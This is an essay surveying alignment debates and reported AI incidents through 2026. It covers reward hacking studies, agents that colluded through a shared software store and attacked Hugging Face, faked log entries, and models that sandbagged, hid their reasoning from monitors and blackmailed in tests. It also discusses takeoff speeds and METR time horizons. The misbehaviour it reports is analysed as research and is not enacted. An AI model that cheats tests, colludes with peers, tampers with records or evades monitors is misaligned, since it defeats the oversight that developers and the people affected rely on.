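In November 2025, Hubinger and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued about whether there will be time to find out. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* to explain why he was still very worried. He compared three ways a model could end up with bad goals, using the odds of catastrophe he had given for each in early 2024.

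He had put the chance that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned agent at 5–10%, and now lowered it to 1–5% because larger models had remained predictors. He had put the chance that reinforcement learning would pick out a malicious character from the many a model can imitate at 10–15%. This had happened, but only in an easy form, with models that wrote down their bad intentions where researchers could read them. His largest estimate, 20–25%, was for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gaining money and influence, and enough training on them might create an agent with lasting goals of its own. He thought developers had not yet done enough of this training to test the idea.

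Garriga-Alonso replied that a new model won't suddenly become able to take over the world, because models cost a great deal to train and improve smoothly. AI developers can learn from failures, as engineers learn from collapsed bridges. An aligned model can help to supervise its slightly cleverer successor, which can supervise the next one, and so on. He compared this to a proof by induction, with Claude 3 Opus as the first step. He also denied that long tasks would produce the agents Hubinger feared. Most mathematically possible agents might pretend to be aligned to protect their goals, but developers don't pick from them at random. They start with models that reason much as people do.

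Hubinger agreed that no single model was likely to suddenly become able to take over the world, and said the main hope was to use each model to align the next. He feared that a misaligned model could quietly sabotage safety research and align its successor with itself. It would not need to take over itself, because it could leave that to a more capable descendant.

He added that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between each model and its supervisor keeps growing. That depends on whether we measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. If successive models can do tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, the difference between neighbours grows from one hour to four, but the ratio stays at two. Neither measure shows whether the weaker model could catch the stronger one cheating, which is what matters for the plan.

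Hidden failures matter much more than visible ones because they accumulate from one generation of models to the next. Suppose each model has a 99% chance of passing good values on to its successor, and nobody can detect a failure. After 20 generations, the chance that the values have survived is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per generation, it is about 36%. If developers can see a failure, they can repair it before training the next model. Smooth progress therefore gives developers many chances to learn, but only if they can recognise what went wrong.

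In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso also argues that current models are no better at hiding a plot than at carrying one out. If they were inclined to take over, it should show in their written reasoning, and he says nobody has seen it there. This is his best argument against the untested-theory view, although it can't rule out inclinations that appear only in more capable models.

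Readers of Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* disputed his picture of how well models already behave. One described a model that couldn't read a document and invented quotations from it that were exactly what he had hoped to find. Garriga-Alonso tried the same task, and the model, which couldn't read the file, gave a short, genuine quotation from memory. He called this a reliability problem but said it had changed his mind a little. If people who can see the transcript can't agree whether a model is lying or confused, we will learn more slowly from AI failures than we do from bridge failures.

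### What the evidence can separate

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the evidence so far can settle. Treat the three explanations as rivals, and give each the same probability, one third, before looking at any evidence. (In reality a person can hold parts of more than one, as Byrnes does.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation after an observation is

P(explanation | observation) = P(explanation) × P(observation | explanation) / P(observation).

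The last quantity is the same for all three explanations, so we only need to multiply each one's probability by how strongly it predicted the observation, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

All three views predict well-behaved chatbots. On the luck view, chatbots behave well because they learned from people. If the theory was mistaken, there is no special reason for them to behave badly. If it is untested, they are too weak for the danger to appear. If models keep misbehaving after heavy reinforcement learning, despite efforts to stop them, that would be more surprising if the theory was mistaken than on the other two views. The luck view predicts it because reward moves models away from human habits, and the untested-theory view predicts it because training makes models more capable agents.

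| | Luck | Mistaken theory | Untested theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of well-behaved chatbots | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability after seeing them | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Chance of persistent misbehaviour after heavy RL | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability after seeing both | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Well-behaved chatbots, which people constantly cite as evidence, hardly change the probabilities. Misbehaviour after heavy reinforcement learning more than halves the probability that the theory was mistaken. That result depends on the figure of 0.2, which fits someone who thinks neural networks are easy to control however developers train them. The figure is unfair to Turner, who conceded that long training on results could be a very bad idea. Using 0.5 instead gives each of the three explanations a probability within two percentage points of one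 third.

Neither observation helps to show whether we were lucky or the theory of the danger is untested, because both explanations predict the two observations equally well. More observations of the same kind wouldn't help either. Researchers would need a case in which the two explanations predict different things.

One test would compare a fairly general agent trained without human text with a language model of the same modest ability. On the luck view, the agent should behave much worse. On the untested-theory view, both may still be too weak to show the danger. Another test would use a far more capable language model with very little reinforcement learning. This model should still behave well if human text keeps models safe, but should start to go wrong if they are safe only because they are weak. Suppose the chance of it behaving well is 0.7 under luck, 0.8 under mistaken theory and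 0.3 under untested theory. If it did behave well, the probabilities of the three views would move from 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41 to about 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22.

That calculation assumes that people could tell whether such a model was behaving well. A model capable enough to deceive its overseers would pass their safety checks whether or not it was safe, so the figure of 0.3 might be close to 0.7, and the test would again fail to separate luck from untested theory. Hubinger therefore wants researchers to look inside models, since a cleverer model may be better at acting aligned without being better at hiding what it thinks. He also wants them to build misaligned models on purpose, so that they can try their methods on cases where they know the answer.

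## Did the advantages survive the return of reinforcement learning?

If language models behave well mainly because they imitate people, heavy reinforcement learning should erode that good behaviour. Developers have in effect been testing this since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first language model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. By mid-2026 the leading models were agents that could work for days on one task. Some of them have cheated, lied and broken into other companies' computers, but developers have trained much of this behaviour out, sometimes within months.

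### What Brandes predicted

In December 2024 Nadav Brandes argued in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* that o1 and its successors were losing what had made language models safe. He objected to open-ended reinforcement learning that makes the model itself more capable, but not to RLHF that makes a model more helpful or to programs that chain together many calls to a model.

Brandes reasoned that a model trained to imitate human writing is under little pressure to become cleverer than the people it imitates. He also saw no reason for it to lie as part of a long plan, because it is trained only to predict the next piece of text. The lies he had seen from language models were mostly "cute and naive".

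He expected that rewarding models for results would change all of this. Models would learn to plan ahead and act strategically. Their written reasoning would no longer show how they had reached an answer, since only the answer would earn reward. Requiring the text to look logical wouldn't help much, because a model could hide useful information in sentences that read like ordinary reasoning. And progress would no longer naturally slow down around human ability.

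### The models of 2025

Early results were mostly discouraging. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with the tests for its code, o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Most of these models would blackmail someone in a test scenario to avoid being replaced. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception, though Anthropic removed most of it before release. Leike was nervous enough to write his colleagues a memo about it.

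In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, and it learned to pass some of them by tampering with the tests. They used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to look for the cheating. GPT-4o caught about 95% of cases when it could read the chain of thought, but only about 60% when it saw just the actions. The researchers then penalised the reasoning model whenever GPT-4o found cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the reasoning model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to.

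This result counts partly against Brandes, because the reasoning stayed informative when training rewarded results and became less informative only when training rewarded reasoning that looked innocent.

Anthropic reported a more worrying experiment in November. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then ran reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It tried to sabotage code for AI safety research about 12% of the time, and it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals. Ordinary RLHF on conversations made it behave well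 in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

One surprisingly simple remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear.

The likely explanation is that a language model has learned from human text which other traits cheats tend to have, so rewarding it for cheating strengthens those traits too. An agent trained without human text could not have learned this association, so pretraining made the problem worse. But pretraining also made the remedy possible, because a language model can be told that cheating is acceptable in a particular case, while a successor to AlphaZero trained without text could not understand the instruction.

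### How the scores came down

Leike wrote in January 2026 that his memo "didn't age well". Anthropic's main measure of alignment is automated auditing, in which one language model tries to lead another into bad behaviour and a third grades the result. For example, the auditor might set up a scenario where the model being tested faces shutdown unless it harms someone. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

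The fixes for blackmail and similar behaviour were simple. Anthropic added some examples of good conduct, prompts for reinforcement learning and artificial data for the reward model. The rate fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and, by Leike's account, stayed there. This is good evidence that pretraining still helps after a lot of reinforcement learning, because such small additions would do little for a model that didn't already have the concepts.

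A model might behave well only because it has noticed that it is in a test. Anthropic removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 notice tests more often. The model then noticed fewer tests and behaved better. It should have behaved worse if its good behaviour had depended on noticing tests.

Leike was judging his own company's work, using a method he calls very imperfect. He also reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to supervise hard tasks with no clear right answer but made little progress, and that nobody there really knows why.

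Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, was cautiously positive two months later. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he wrote that AI had passed the point where people could reliably supervise it by themselves, but that alignment was still improving. He attributed the improvement partly to the absence of very significant scheming or collusion among models, which let developers use one model to monitor another. He called this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far.

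### The attack on Hugging Face

Four months after Barak's post, OpenAI's agents colluded on a large scale. In early July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof. Perhaps 30–40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the required way.

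OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave each other messages in an internal software store. OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

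The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. But they had concluded from the paper on ExploitGym that a grader would check their records and reject any improperly obtained flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read the agents' records, so they could have earned full marks just by submitting the flags.

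This was reward hacking, like the boat's circling in the lagoon, but it drew on abilities that the boat's agent lacked. The agents inferred from a paper how someone would judge them, divided the work and wrote messages to recruit one another. Some ruined their own chances to gather information for the group.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time, over 90% joined in anyway, because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. At least one refused, describing the activity as malicious.

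The investigators could describe motives in this detail because the agents wrote out their reasoning. At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and at least 96 records contained faked entries, though all the ones the investigators spotted were small tests. The agents showed no interest in disguising their chain of thought.

It isn't clear how much of this behaviour came from reinforcement learning. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading public model, with the filters against hacking switched off. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, but one researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they took orders from each other so readily.

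### Was it mainly a failure of security?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with the security specialists who blame OpenAI. They argue that the company took inadequate precautions and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. They expect further spending on control to achieve more than further spending on alignment. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and gave too little attention to the risks of testing a model before release.

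The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that summer. In 10 of the 122 security tests it ran with live internet access, agents went beyond the limits of the test, for a total of 19 cases. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

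Weak security let the agents do damage, but it doesn't explain why they tried. Such attempts were common, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that controlling such agents is an unsolved problem.

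OpenAI's poor security has little bearing on whether we were lucky to get language models first, because an agent trained purely on reward would have needed the same precautions, and a careless company could have neglected them just as easily. The agents' readiness to cheat does count against the idea that we were lucky, because it suggests that habits learned from human writing only weakly restrained them once the task became impossible.

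### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives some results from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the last test, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
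| Tries to get round a warning or a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside a security exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra. It designed the planted-target test after the July attack. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of that test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks.

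OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had both models continue each one from the same point. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If the two models were equally prone to it, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one comparison in 1,000. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra why some notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running program and used it to read Slack messages. Astra also searched for passwords and keys more often than Sol.

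Neither model was flagged at the highest severity level, which is for actions that form part of a wider plan against the company's wishes. However, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as about one in 18,000. An event with probability p in each of n trials has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never occurring, and that chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n, which gives the one in 18,000 here. At that rate, a company that started 20,000 agents would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one such action. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in July, and many of them ran for days.

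The results of AISI's pre-release tests of Astra look much less reassuring. AISI simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the agent seemed to have internet access by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

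Skill may explain part of the gap, because a model completes an attack only if it both tries and succeeds. If both models tried equally often, Astra would have to succeed 4.6 times as often as Sol to produce this gap. But AISI also says Astra carried out various kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

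OpenAI and AISI may both be right. Astra seems to have learned to avoid the kind of cheating that happened in July without learning to respect limits in general. AISI says past incidents help testers find related failures, but finding entirely new kinds of failure remains an open problem.

Astra's output also often includes suspicions that it is being tested, which makes its results harder to interpret. These appeared 9.6% of the time on the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, they appeared 50.6% of the time at the highest reasoning effort, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks where either model's output included such a suspicion, it still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol.

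In AISI's simulations, the same suspicion could make Astra look worse than it is, because it may have attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake. This is only partly reassuring, because in some earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated and then acted on them.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. A monitor that sees only actions can usually catch plainly destructive ones, such as deleting a database. It is much less useful against sandbagging, where a model does badly on a test on purpose, because the mistakes can look just like accidental ones.

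Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it was able to sandbag undetected. Simply telling it that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes made it write much less.

Korbak and his colleagues warned in 2025 that developers might lose readable reasoning by training the reasoning itself or by changing the design of their models. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. OpenAI is still trying to explain the growth, but is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise what Astra wrote in its reasoning, and that no change of design is responsible. This advantage of language models is therefore shrinking even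 though no one decided to give it up.

The change also affects the count of serious flags, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour on the replayed tasks from the chain of thought. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's. Then Sol's 73 flags and Astra's 34 would each correspond to about 81 actual cases. The monitor probably didn't get that much worse, because the serious cases OpenAI describes involve actions that are obvious from the record. But even a smaller decline would make Astra look better than it is.

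Brandes was right that reinforcement learning would make the reasoning less trustworthy, though it took longer than he expected and so far hasn't happened in the way he predicted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking sentences, so a task too long to do without written reasoning should still leave evidence. Most of the evasion came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring.

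### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

The improvement from Sol to Astra didn't continue into the next version. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

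It had also become better at finishing difficult jobs. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on how hard it is to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. An agent has to get past some barriers to be useful, but if it is rewarded for doing so, it may not distinguish a software bug from a security rule. This is close to what Brandes feared, although OpenAI hadn't yet established what caused the decline.

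TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026) reports that another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in November with tighter protections against hacking. AISI tested an earlier version on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both took control of their target in every completed run, while Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. AISI had expected to use the test for months.

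The test had no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It also measured skill with safeguards disabled, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra respects limits better than the version OpenAI shelved. The test is relevant to Brandes's prediction about human ability because the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and devised new techniques, and reward for results can keep improving those skills after there is nobody left to imitate.

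### Which advantages are left

Models clearly still know what people value after reinforcement learning, but this knowledge has restrained their behaviour less than optimists hoped. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had always asked whether an AI that knew what people value would also care. A real gap between knowing and caring appeared in July, when most of the agents on the message board knew the attack was wrong but took part anyway. However, their aim was a good mark on a test, which is very different from seizing power.

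People can still direct these models in ordinary language. In one batch of AISI's simulations, Astra broke the limits in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 after AISI ruled out using the internet more explicitly. At that rate, Astra would still break the limits in 80 of 20,000 runs, and an instruction helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of.

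The tendency to act like a decent person has become less dependable. In chatbots it came largely from pretraining and a little further training. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to changes at every stage, from the choice of pretraining text to the grading in reinforcement learning, and one version later the behaviour got worse again. Good behaviour now depends heavily on what each developer rewards. In an agent trained from scratch, it would have depended entirely on those rewards. Language models therefore probably keep some advantage, but it is smaller than in 2023.

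The period in which models understood people but could do little on their own is over. Readable reasoning is still useful, but this advantage has weakened in at least one leading model and could weaken further.

Nobody has tested any of these advantages on systems well beyond human ability. Anthropic's repairs depended on people reading and understanding what the models did. Leike expects that improving a model past that point will feel like raising its score on a test that developers can't look at and don't fully trust. He hopes that models about as good as people at alignment research will work out what to do. One reader of his post replied that if copies of a single model do the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, with no independent researchers to catch them.

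The Hugging Face investigators have already faced a version of this problem. Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for three people to read in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They didn't see it lie to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

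## Did visible, step-by-step progress give the world useful warning?

Another supposed benefit of language models is that they let society see AGI coming, because anyone can talk to one and each version is somewhat better than the last. The attack on Hugging Face also gave people a chance to react before a more capable swarm did something worse. It did little lasting damage, and outsiders could read a detailed account of it about six weeks later.

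OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published three months after ChatGPT, argues that a gradual transition to AGI gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, and that releasing weaker systems first reduces the number of problems with only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, though the argument may still be correct.

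Warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. Let A be the date when the public recognises a danger, D the date when AI becomes capable of it, and R the time an effective response takes. Then

useful warning = (D − A) − R.

If the result is negative, people saw the danger coming and still responded too late.

### The fire alarm and the gradual takeoff

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, predicted that nobody would get a clear signal to act. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm gets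 them moving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too.

He expected many signs of progress in AI, but none that people would generally accept as a warning. Whenever a machine does something impressive, critics can say that the task was easier than people thought. Experts are little help, because a technology can seem decades away even to the people about to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later.

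A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that shows the 1. If AGI depends on a single discovery of this kind, we can't tell when it will come by watching progress.

Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. A worse version of something is usually easier to build, and he thought a worse version of AGI would have almost as much impact. He therefore expected weaker systems to change the world a great deal before AGI arrived. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Christiano still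 gave a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance.

People often call his forecast "slow takeoff". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to that term because listeners assume it means AGI is far away, and prefers "smooth" and "sharp". Smooth progress can also be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

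Christiano was right that useful but inferior versions would come first. Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots before any chatbot could do a whole job. His economic test remains open because world output is not yet doubling at anything near that rate. The main dispute was about what happens once AI can do AI research, which is only now beginning.

Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain open to dispute. He was less accurate about the public mood. He expected any general panic to follow a Hollywood film and focus on relatively trivial dangers, but the alarm of 2023 followed a real product, and much of it was about extinction.

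### From GPT-2 to the first laws

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published samples of the model's writing but released only a small version, for fear that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in stages and the full model nine months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI now calls this "outsized caution" and blames it on having imagined AGI as a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replies that releasing the model in stages was already the gradual approach. Brundage seems right, since the delay did OpenAI little harm and nobody could have known beforehand how much people would misuse the model.

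GPT-3 followed in mid-2020. Developers with access could see how general it was, but governments did very little in response. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

| Response | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | March 2023 | 4 |
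| Researchers and company heads sign a statement on the risk of extinction | May 2023 | 6 |
| 28 countries and the EU meet at Bletchley Park in Britain | November 2023 | 11 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | August 2025 | 32 |
| California's law on frontier models takes effect | January 2026 | 37 |

The public noticed quickly. A commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* cites a YouGov poll from April 2023 in which 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Another commenter wondered whether this was the fire alarm after all.

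Statements and meetings came within a year, but binding rules took about three. Some of the early response did not last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The next month, a successor to the Bletchley summit was held in Paris without "safety" in its title, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

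In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says a backlash was inevitable. When worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. An early warning can therefore use up public attention before the danger arrives.

He also thinks companies could have done little with extra time in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of the models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly argues that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. This is reasonable for experiments on models, but governments could still have used the early years to write laws, and companies could have used them to improve their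 security.

### The reaction of 2026

In mid-July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body to test the industry's strongest models. That month employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about "pacing the frontier", or keeping progress slow enough for safety work to keep up. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. By 19 August the White House was planning to vet the strongest models before their wide release, and Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the companies to racing drivers slowing under a yellow flag, but added that they had no formal agreement to slow down.

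Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out in September, about eight weeks after the disclosure. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his worry that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He asked for outside evaluators with employee-level access, coordination among companies in democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments.

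OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

On 30 November, four years after ChatGPT's release, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 others would follow. Smaller-scale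 research continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied the same day by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

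Kapoor and Narayanan think the summer's events support their view that AI's dangers will appear gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the reaction was fierce. The pauses since then are decent evidence that such warnings can influence companies within months. But the pauses were all voluntary, and companies can end them whenever they like. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

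If he is right that the danger could arrive between March and September 2027, the public had about four and a half years' notice counting from ChatGPT, but only 8 to 14 months counting from the attack. Europe took 32 months after ChatGPT to get binding rules in place. A response that took as long would come about two years before the danger if it started with ChatGPT, but a year and a half to two years too late if it started with the attack. Even the two-year margin is generous, because the European and Californian rules were already in force in July 2026 and didn't prevent the attack.

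### METR's time horizons

METR, the testing organisation that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, also publishes the best-known measure of how quickly AI agents improve. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a task takes a person and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

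METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached an hour, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached just over three and a half hours. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months.

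If the length of task that agents can do doubles every d, it takes d × log₂(H/h) to grow from h to H. Suppose the public recognises the danger when agents can do one-hour tasks, and agents become dangerous when they can do a month's work, about 167 hours. Growing from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, or 7.4d. The one-month threshold is arbitrary, since nobody knows what length of task would make an agent dangerous.

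| Doubling time | Months from one-hour to one-month tasks | Months left after a 32-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 48 | 16 |
| 4 months | 30 | −2 |
| 89 days | 22 | −10 |

A legislature that would have been comfortably early at the old rate is late at either of the newer ones, even if it works just as fast. If the doubling time is four months, Anthropic's six-week delay is about a third of the doubling time, and its 14-day wait is about a ninth.

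METR attaches several warnings to these figures. A correction to its method in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. That changes the dates very little, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. A bigger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by spring. A horizon at 50% success is also a poor guide to jobs where failing half the time would be unacceptable, and most real work is messier than tasks a program can score.

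The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". The steady doubling of the horizon had been the best answer to the comparison with a 20-sided die, because it gave people a rough countdown. That countdown has become unreliable just as the time available to respond has become short.

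### Progress that outsiders can't see

The public sees a model only when a company releases it, and by then the company may have a better one. This gap matters more as companies use their unreleased models to speed up research.

From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

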